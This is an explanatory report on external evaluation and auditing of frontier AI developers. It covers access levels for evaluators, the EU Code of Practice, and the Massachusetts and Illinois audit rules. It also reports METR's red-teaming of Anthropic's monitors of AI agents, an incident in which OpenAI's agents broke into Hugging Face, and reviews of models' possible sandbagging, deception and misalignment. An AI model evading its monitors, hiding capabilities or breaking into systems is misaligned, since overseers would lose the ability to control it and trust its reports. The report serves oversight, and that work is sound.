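The company first decides what it wants from the outsider. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading developers, says third parties can confirm a developer's results, add an independent method or supply missing expertise. An evaluator can confirm a score by repeating the company's own tasks, but an independent method needs tasks the company has never seen. The company hires a laboratory to run both kinds of task.

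Before signing, the company checks the laboratory's independence. It asks about shares in the company, other recent contracts, close relationships between the two staffs, and how much of the laboratory's income the fee would represent. A laboratory that gets 70% of its income from one developer has a strong financial reason not to upset it, even if the contract requires independence. The two sides fix the fee in advance, and the company has to pay it whatever the result.

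The company and the laboratory then agree on access and time. The contract specifies the model version, because the company may keep training the model while the laboratory is testing it. It also covers the scaffold, which affects performance, as OpenAI notes in its advice on third-party evaluations. The laboratory therefore asks for the company's best scaffold and for permission to build its own.

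The company and the outside laboratory both have secrets to protect. A version of the model that never refuses could help a dishonest evaluator attack someone, and technical data from the model can reveal its design. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically and records of which files each evaluator opened. The laboratory's private tasks will pass through the company's servers. If the company stores them and later trains on them, they will be useless for testing the next model, so the contract should forbid this.

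Publication is often the hardest term to settle. The laboratory needs the right to publish an unfavourable result by a fixed date, because a company that could veto publication could hire several evaluators and release only the most flattering report. The company, in turn, needs to see the draft first so that it can correct errors and remove details that would help an attacker.

The laboratory uses its own scaffold and gets the model to solve 27 of the company's tasks. The company has to respond, so it reads the transcripts and sees that the laboratory's scaffold kept better notes between steps. It accepts the score, adds the safeguards that its framework requires at a score of 25, and pays the laboratory to attack them. It could have disputed the result, for example by showing that some of the 27 flags came from a fault in the test software. Either way, it should put its reasons in writing,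 because a regulator who sees both 16 and 27 will want to know which figure the company relied on.

### Three levels of access

Outside testers may get anything from a few days with an ordinary API to a detailed view of the model's internal activity. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues separate three things a developer can grant: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three access levels, AL1, AL2 and AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before.

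| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Tests it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Prompts and outputs, including written reasoning; earlier and helpful-only versions; filters on or off | The system prompt and tools, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal results, a description of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | Question sets, agent tasks, jailbreaks and basic red-teaming |
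| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its words, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Detailed internal test methods and the settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days | Fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities, closer estimates of rare behaviour, targeted attacks on safeguards |
| AL3 (white-box) | Full view of internal activity and the ability to change it, training with the evaluator's own objective, direct access to the filters | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Looking inside the model for signs of sandbagging or deception, and checking the developer's results against its transcripts |

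Log-probabilities are an example of what AL2 access can add to AL1. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, and an interface can report the logarithm of that probability. Suppose a model facing a yes-or-no choice would pick the harmful option once in 10,000 times. An evaluator at AL1 would need about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it once. At AL2, the evaluator may be able to read a value of −9.2 for that option, and e^−9.2 is about one in 10,000. The method works best for short answers, because a long harmful answer can be worded in many ways and the evaluator would have to add up the probabilities of all of them.

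Under AL3, the weights can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators work through a special interface or at the developer's offices. But when Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues published their paper in January 2026, they knew of no white-box test by outsiders on a model with private weights. The evidence that evaluators find more problems with white-box access comes from models with public weights.

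More of one kind of access can't always make up for less of another. Log-probabilities save time because they give precise results from fewer runs, but having many internal reports is of little use to an evaluator with five days to test. An AL1 evaluator who has read every document may still miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, because there are too many possible inputs to try.

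Charnock and colleagues tie the levels to the Code of Practice because the code requires "appropriate" access for evaluators without saying what that means in practice. The code allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and they match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. They treat AL1 as the minimum for signatories, perhaps enough for a small update or a low-risk model. They suggest AL2 for a large jump in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the results.

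This is the researchers' reading of the code, and the Commission could read it differently. Because they relied on public information, developers may already grant more access than the researchers knew. Their case that AL2 is the state of the art also combines examples from separate projects, such as fine-tuning in one and log-probabilities in another, rather than citing one evaluation that had all the access AL2 requires. But a developer that offers less than AL1 would now have trouble claiming that nobody knew what outsiders needed.

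In practice, outside testers have had less time than even the lowest level calls for. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In that time, testers can run existing tests, but they can seldom design new ones or repeat those that failed.

### When the Code of Practice requires outsiders

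Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's chapter requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to evaluating it themselves. The external evaluators must know the risk in question, have experience testing models, have adequate information security, and agree to protect any confidential information they receive.

Under the chapter's test of independence, an evaluator can't depend on the developer financially, operationally or for its management, and the developer can't control its conclusions. The test doesn't set the share of income from a developer above which an evaluator counts as financially dependent. A laboratory that earns 5% of its income from a developer has a much better claim to independence than one that earns 70%, but the AI Office will have to judge the cases in between.

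A developer may do without external evaluators in two situations:

- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a reference model that has already been through the process. A smaller version that scores no higher than the original on any relevant test might qualify.
- The developer looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

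The exception for a failed search could matter a great deal while so few organisations do this work. A developer could also make its own search fail by offering a week of black-box access at a low fee, then report that nobody suitable had applied. The AI Office should ask for the terms of the offer and the date the developer first approached evaluators, as well as proof that the search failed.

### The Massachusetts proposal

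No US state yet requires outsiders to test models for catastrophic risk. Illinois's yearly audit will check whether a developer follows its framework and makes the required disclosures. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a provision that would go further, as part of an economic development bill.

Under the Massachusetts Legislature's text of the Senate bill, a large frontier developer would have to engage at least one third party to evaluate its models for every category of catastrophic risk. The evaluations would take place within 30 days of each of the developer's risk reports and at least once every 120 days. The evaluator would also assess how far the models could automate AI research. It would review the developer's latest risk report, assess the report's rigour and whether its redactions were appropriate, and identify any claims it disagreed with.

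The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models, unredacted documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the work. The developer would have to answer relevant questions, but could insist that evaluators read documents on its premises or take no copies. The evaluator would publish its report within 30 days of delivering it. The report could omit only what the developer may redact from its own publications, such as trade secrets or details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

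The bill's independence test uses nearly the same words as the Code of Practice. The bill also regulates payment, which is usually the main threat to independence. If the state has not arranged other funding, the developer may pay the evaluator a reasonable market rate, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. Before starting, the evaluator would have to certify its independence to the state attorney general and list its funding sources and other recent work for the developer. The attorney general would set standards for evaluators, explore a licensing system and, if the legislature provided the money, arrange public or pooled funding.

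Ryan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the state could not use the findings to halt AI development. The provision would produce public evidence, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model.

Anthropic supports the provision, as do the advocacy groups Encode and Secure AI Project, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI opposes it and would prefer states to follow Illinois. The company told Ryan the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect against the same risks. Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart.

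Fowler's comparison fairly describes the difference in effort, but inspecting a developer's paperwork wouldn't have found the 27 solved tasks in the example above. The better argument against the provision is that evaluators may not have the capacity to meet it. If ten developers each needed three evaluations a year in several risk categories, today's small group of evaluators might turn to quick, repetitive testing to keep up.

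The provision may never become law. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the House passed its version of the bill on July 8 without any rules for frontier AI, and the Senate passed its own on July 24. A committee of both chambers began trying to reconcile them on July 30 and had not finished by December 3. The bill will lapse if the two chambers don't agree on a final text by January 5, 2027. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), the amendment that added the provision, gives January 1, 2027 as the earliest start for the evaluations, so a late agreement could come after that date.

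### Who does the testing, and on what legal footing

Government institutes do some of the most sensitive testing. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites national security as one reason for states to run their own evaluations, and says that repeated tests help governments prepare for new risks. The institute has no AI regulation to enforce, so it depends on developers' cooperation. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has also tested models under voluntary agreements.

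Outside testers can still get deep access when a developer cooperates. OpenAI and Anthropic have let both institutes examine several versions of their safeguards, along with design details and known weaknesses. But a developer can decline next time. The European Commission, by contrast, can order a developer to give it access for an evaluation.

Private evaluators such as METR work under contracts with developers. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its users don't share. SecureBio specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture has recently started evaluating Anthropic's models. A legal duty to hire an evaluator, such as the one Massachusetts is considering, creates demand for these organisations but doesn't give any particular one the right to test a developer's models.

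Evaluators have begun to set common terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of such organisations, has a voluntary standard called AEF-1, whose terms include enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. A small laboratory can cite the standard when a large developer offers less.

### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

An external evaluation in 2026 tested the system around a model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer. In such an assessment, outsiders get employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents, usually at the developer's offices.

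Anthropic's staff use AI agents in their work, and monitoring systems check those agents for harmful actions. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming some of these monitoring systems, looking for ways an agent could misbehave without setting off an alarm. An outsider with only API access could not have done this, since customers never see the monitors.

The tester found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Each one is solid evidence because it is a specific way past a specific monitor, which Anthropic's staff can reproduce and fix. But the pilot involved only one person, a short period and a narrow range of Anthropic's internal activity, so it can't show whether the monitoring as a whole is strong or weak.

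Nor can one tester's count show how many flaws remain. Two testers working separately could give a rough estimate. If one finds n₁ flaws, the other finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one tester finds six flaws, the other finds five, and three are the same. The estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. Together they have found eight different flaws, so about two remain. The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice both testers tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. With numbers this small the estimate is only a guide, but it is more informative than one tester's list alone.

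In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, carried out a second embedded assessment, spending six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They could not query the model involved, so they could not rerun its behaviour to test an explanation. They also had no direct access to relevant data from OpenAI's infrastructure. There was so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Working on site is therefore not enough if the contract excludes access to the model or the logs.

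### Whether companies act on the findings

An external evaluation reduces risk only if someone acts on it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 18, 2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public signs that companies had acted on these evaluations.

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. They narrowed the 1,120 distinct findings in these reports to 211 adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set beforehand.

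The researchers then searched for a specific and proportionate response to each of the 179. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented a measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found none for 154 findings, or 86%. They found evidence that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of these led to binding action.

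Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of serious findings that had no documented response. That figure would include flaws that a company fixed quietly, or fixed publicly without crediting the evaluator. Companies have a reason to keep some fixes quiet, because a detailed description could help attackers find similar flaws. The classification also depends on judgments about which findings were significant and which responses were proportionate. Casper is also a co-author of both papers by Charnock and colleagues, which argue for giving outsiders more access, so readers may want to see another group repeat the classification.

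Despite these doubts, the study exposes a serious gap. If a company fixes a flaw without saying so, neither the evaluator nor the public can tell, and a regulator would have to ask. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in fields such as drugs, energy and finance, and recommend formal rules for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. A contract can include basic versions of these rules. The company in the earlier example could promise a written answer within 30 days and pay for a retest.

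### Evaluators inside the company

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". It proposes that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The team would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff, and committed Anthropic to the arrangement regardless of what its competitors did.

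Amodei's reason was that Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (essay quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator who can open the original files doesn't have to rely on Anthropic's selection.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that outsiders usually test models too late. They have usually tested the final version shortly before its release, but the company may have used the model internally for months by then, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during that earlier period. Many risks also depend on the company's controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and no test of the final version can measure those controls. Apollo Research hopes to become an embedded evaluator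 itself, so it stands to benefit if companies adopt the idea.

The essay's proposal was soon put into practice. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

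#### The risk of capture

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. As evidence of the closeness, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

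Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics outside the field have also attacked some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that has long supported work on AI risk. Gyges fears that such evaluators will be too friendly to the company, while other critics may suspect them of exaggerating the danger. Evaluators can answer both concerns by publishing their evidence and methods, so that people who distrust them can check the work.

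Anthropic's stated safeguards deal with part of the problem. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Several evaluators with different backgrounds are harder to capture than one, provided they examine some of the same things.

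None of this removes social ties, and an embedded team will form new ones. People who share an office with engineers for a year may find it harder to write that those engineers were careless. Bank supervisors face the same pressure, but they answer to a government agency and the bank can't dismiss them. Rotating staff would help, as would a cooling-off period before evaluators can take a job at the company. Charnock, Williams and colleagues list cooling-off periods as a way to protect company secrets, but these periods would also reduce evaluators' temptation to please a future employer.

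#### Redaction and revoked access

Anthropic says it can't publish everything its evaluators see, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Commercial sensitivity is a much broader reason to withhold information than the danger of misuse, and a company could apply it to almost any embarrassing fact about how it trained a model.

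Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that the evaluator keep editorial control and the developer have only a narrowly defined right to redact. The evaluator would also state whether the redactions affect its conclusions. A reader who sees "the company removed two passages, and one affects our finding on monitoring" knows to ask for more. They also recommend detailed public reports at least every three months and a published plan from the developer for each recommendation it accepts. Serious unresolved problems should go to the board or another oversight body. If that fails, they should go to a government agency as the practice matures.

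Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer with voluntary terms. Anthropic could sign a long contract with a penalty for ending it early, or promise to announce any withdrawal of access and the reason for it. Either would make it harder to end the arrangement quietly, but the company would still be choosing its own inspector. A law like the Massachusetts provision would require a developer to keep giving access to a qualified evaluator, although the developer could still replace one it found too critical. To prevent that, the attorney general would have to assign the evaluators, but the Senate's text leaves the choice to the developer.

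## Auditing a developer against its claims and the law

The outside laboratory's test showed that the company's model could solve 27 hacking tasks, but not whether the company then followed its safety framework or described the episode accurately in public. An auditor would check both, and from 2028 Illinois will require large developers to hire one every year.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose the framework requires stronger safeguards before release once any test shows that a model can solve 25 tasks. The laboratory reports on March 3 that the model solved 27, and the company releases the model on March 20. The company states in its transparency report that the required safeguards were in place at release. An auditor arrives the following January.

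The auditor first fixes the criteria: the version of the framework in force on March 20, the relevant law and the company's published statements. The auditor should also settle vague wording at this stage, because otherwise the company can later pick whichever meaning fits the evidence. If the framework promises "robust" filters, the auditor and the company should agree in writing on what would count as robust, or the auditor should state that nobody can audit that promise.

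The auditor then traces each published number back to the test logs to check whether the report is accurate, and traces each logged test forward to the report to check whether any were left out. If the company had reported only its own score of 16, that number would have passed every check. To find the score of 27, the auditor has to start from something the report's writers didn't control, such as the list of jobs on the company's computers or the laboratory's invoice.

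Auditors also interview staff separately and repeat some of the work, for example by rescoring 20 transcripts. They give more weight to records that software created at the time than to memos that staff wrote later at the auditors' request.

The deployment logs show that the new filters reached most customers on March 19. One data centre, which handled 4% of requests, didn't have them until March 29.

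The auditor now has to judge whether this deviation is material, meaning that it could reasonably change the decision of someone relying on the report. The auditor has good grounds for calling it material, even though it affected only 4% of requests for nine days, because an attacker needs only one unprotected route. The published statement was also wrong, and whether it was dishonest depends on what the company knew on March 20.

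The auditor then issues an opinion. In financial auditing, a qualified opinion means that the company complied except where the auditor says otherwise, and an adverse opinion means that the failures were widespread. A disclaimer means that the auditor could not get enough evidence to reach a conclusion. A company could get a disclaimer by withholding its logs, so readers shouldn't treat one as a mild pass.

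In the follow-up, the company gives a remedy and a date for each finding, and the auditor checks that the remedy works. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors, without influence over the conclusions. They also want each opinion to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when they no longer hold, because changes to a model or its software can make a finding misleading within days or weeks.

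### Limited and reasonable assurance

ISAE 3000, the main international standard for assurance work outside financial statements, has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to support a positive conclusion, for example that the company complied with its framework in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that they found nothing to suggest the company had failed to comply.

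A clean sample is stronger evidence of compliance when the sample is larger. If staff made thousands of routine decisions under the framework, such as granting access to a model, and broke the rules in 5% of them, an auditor who reads ten records at random has about a 60% chance of seeing no violation (0.95^10). With 59 records, that chance falls to just under 5%, so a clean sample of 59 gives about 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%.

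The company may make only four or five release decisions a year, so the auditor should read the file on every one. Even a very large sample does not protect against the company deleting records or never writing them.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Accounting's two assurance levels describe how much evidence the auditor collected. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which focus instead on how much a reader must still take on trust, including that the company did not deceive the auditor.

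- AAL-1 is the peak of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one system. At this level, an auditor might test the hypothetical company's model and read a description of its filters, but would have to trust the company that customers receive the same version.
- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of the company as a whole. The auditor could read the test logs and the minutes of the release meeting, and could ask about models that only staff use. An auditor with this access would have a fair chance of finding the nine-day gap.
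- At AAL-3, the auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted. Instead of accepting a folder of logs, for example, the auditor might collect them directly from the company's computers and check that nobody had altered them.
- At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out materially significant deception, which in this case would include a second, secret set of test results.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that every frontier developer start at AAL-1 and that the most advanced move to AAL-2 soon. They say the two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and propose research and pilots to make them feasible.

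The levels combine access, scope and scepticism in a single number, so some audits won't fit any level well. An auditor might have deep access to one model but no view of the rest of the company. A regulator should therefore read the description of the work as well as the level. An AAL-2 opinion can be good evidence that a company followed its framework, but a regulator shouldn't rely on it to end an investigation into whether the company forged its records.

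### The Illinois audit clause

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Act's audit as a shift from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification. The audit rules, in Section 10(d), leave several important choices to developers and auditors.

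| Subject | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | Demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models | There is no licence or register, and the developer chooses the auditor |
| Method | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices | Which standards suit a safety framework, and whether assurance is limited or reasonable |
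| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result | Consulting work, job moves and how long one auditor may stay |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents | Who decides what is necessary if the two sides disagree |
| Main finding | Whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10, with any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations | How much a developer can fall short and still comply substantially |
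| Internal controls | A detailed assessment, including whether the developer has appointed senior people and given them enough authority | What counts as adequate control |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted report on the developer's website within 30 days of receiving the report, with a copy to the state | When the auditor must finish |

The developer may impose security rules on the auditor, such as on-site review or limits on notes and copies. These rules protect secrets, but an auditor who can't keep copies will find it harder to defend a disputed finding later. The report must therefore describe the information the auditor reviewed as well as the method. It must also name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

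The audit covers compliance with Section 10, which sets the duties on safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and false statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state is in Section 15, and whistleblower protections are in Section 20. An auditor could therefore give a clean opinion to a developer that reported an incident late, unless the delay also violated the developer's framework or made one of its statements misleading.

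An auditor could find that the hypothetical company substantially complied and still list the nine-day gap as a material deviation, so readers should check the deviations before relying on the overall finding.

The review of internal controls may be the most valuable part of the audit. A company can name a head of safety who has no power to delay a release. The auditor can ask whether that person has ever tried to stop one, and what happened.

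Developers may redact the published report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

State officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact that copy too. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the legislature evidently expected officials to obtain one in some cases, but Section 10 gives them no clear right to it. An unfavourable opinion carries no penalty itself, so the attorney general has to sue over the underlying breach and may need the full report to prove it.

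#### What changed after May 2026

The audit clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 19, is the same as the one in the enacted text, but the legislature changed who counts as a frontier developer, which affects who needs an auditor.

The May version said that a company that trained a model did not count as the developer of a version that an unaffiliated person had modified. It also said that the person who modified the model could count as a frontier developer if the modified version met the definition. The enacted text contains neither provision.

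The framework duty still applies to "the large frontier developer's frontier models", so the original company has a good argument that it is not responsible for a version made by someone else. But it can no longer cite an express exclusion, and a large company that fine-tunes another company's model has less guidance on whether it needs an audit.

#### An audit of the company, with no required model test

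The Illinois statute requires a third-party audit of the developer's compliance. This is narrower than the description in DLA Piper (2026), which calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. None of the seven items in the auditor's report is a test of a model, so an auditor could complete them all without prompting one.

An auditor who doubts a score may still want to repeat the test, and could argue that access to the model is reasonably necessary. If the developer promised state-of-the-art elicitation in its framework, the auditor has to judge whether one attempt per task met that standard. But if the developer promised only "appropriate testing", the auditor may have little reason to look further, even if a better scaffold would let the model solve 40 tasks.

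### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

No developer has yet had an Illinois audit, but METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how an outsider can weigh a company's claims. On October 20, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend.

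#### The claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this conclusion with eight claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would cause little expected harm, and that safeguards would probably prevent some of the harm from misalignment it doesn't know about.

The third claim is that unknown, severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this on four arguments, drawn from its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained these models, and its alignment tests. It says each argument shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger overall claim depends on combining them.

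An auditor should ask whether the four arguments could all fail for the same reason. If a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the model is severely misaligned, or odds of 1 to 4, and each argument divides the odds by three, four independent arguments would bring the odds to 1 to 324, or about 0.3%. If all four depended on the model not recognising when Anthropic was studying it, they might count for little more than one, leaving odds of about 1 to 12, or 8%. These numbers are illustrative, but Anthropic itself lists underestimating evaluation awareness as a limitation of its assessment.

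#### The evidence and the conclusion

METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. METR did not receive employee-like access until later. A review that takes its facts from one company document belongs near the bottom of the assurance scale.

Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made small changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all its conclusions. Still, the veto means that published reviews may not be representative of all reviews.

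Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

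METR agreed with Anthropic, but the reason it agreed matters more to a regulator than the agreement itself, because an argument from limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable. The conclusion about July's models is therefore weak evidence about next year's, even if Anthropic keeps every safeguard in place.

#### METR's other reviews

In an earlier review, in May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's conclusion separately from the evidence for it. Anthropic had claimed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

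METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations. It also published a second version of its review that accounted for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. METR kept both versions, so readers could see what the original report had got wrong.

By November, METR had much more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that July's models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

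The public could see less of the evidence for this judgement. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

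Deeper access can therefore make an auditor better informed but leave everyone else more dependent on the auditor's judgement. The same problem will arise with an Illinois auditor. Letting a regulator read the full report would reduce that dependence.

### Whether standards and auditors exist

NetChoice, a US trade association for internet companies, objects that these audits have no settled standards and too few qualified auditors. In the US, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally means the accounting profession's rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules cover how to plan an audit and collect evidence, but not how many attempts a hacking test should allow.

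Supporters can reply that the delay until 2028 gives the field time to prepare. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* put that time at about a year and a half when the legislature passed the bill, but less than 13 months now remain. Supporters have a better argument from the history of financial auditing. The US began requiring audited accounts from listed companies in the 1930s, and accountants adopted their first general set of auditing standards in the late 1940s. If legislators had waited for finished standards, there would have been much less demand for anyone to write them.

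Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove cleanly. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She thinks outsiders should first produce more evidence by forming hypotheses and testing them, as scientists do.

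Cotra wants these investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and outside scientists could judge the quality of the investigators' work. She accepts that confidentiality and limited staff will prevent full openness. In its own report on the Hugging Face break-in, METR described its methods but left out the prompts it gave its AI agents.

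Her argument is strong against audits that certify a model won't escape human control, but much weaker against audits of whether a company ran a promised test, who read the result, and when the safeguards went live. Auditors can check those facts now, but they should not word their opinions so that they sound like findings that the model is safe.

### Criteria that the audited company wrote

Illinois requires an audit of whether a developer meets its duties under the law, but the most important duty is to follow a framework that the developer itself wrote. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks between 8% and 35%. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a developer fully complied with its framework even if that framework had scored only 35%.

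Companies can also change the criteria. In its August report, Anthropic lists new versions of its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, both changed since the previous report. A new threshold may well be better, but if a company gets a clean opinion two years in a row, readers need to know whether the criteria changed in between.

Supporters of the Illinois approach can reply that an audit makes promises harder to break, even those a developer wrote itself. Auditors can also expose vague promises by reporting that they had nothing definite to check. But lawyers may respond by removing definite promises from the next version. They might replace "we will run ten attempts on each task", which is easy to audit, with "we will consider repeated attempts where appropriate", which is safer for the company.

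Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors more freedom. Auditors would compare the company with regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies, and could define their own measures. Illinois lets auditors recommend improvements to the developer's compliance processes, but a developer can ignore the recommendations without breaching the audit clause. A legal minimum for testing, such as the Code of Practice's rules on elicitation, would do more than such recommendations to improve a weak framework.

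### Payment by the audited company

The ban on result-based fees stops a developer from offering a bonus for a clean opinion, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. The auditor may also hope to sell the developer other services. In 2000, the year before the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from other work for Enron than from the audit.

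A field experiment in India gives better evidence than a single scandal. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits of factories in Gujarat. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its auditor, and auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

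The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. A smokestack reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about internal controls. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that the way a client chooses and pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports.

Supporters of company-paid audits can argue that the alternative needs public money, which legislatures may not provide. But the Illinois Act already makes large developers share the cost of administering it, and the state could use a similar levy to pay auditors and assign them itself. Short of that, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and audit firms.

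### What earlier audit mandates produced

New York City was early to require audits of AI. Since July 2023, it has enforced a law that requires employers using certain hiring software to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups.

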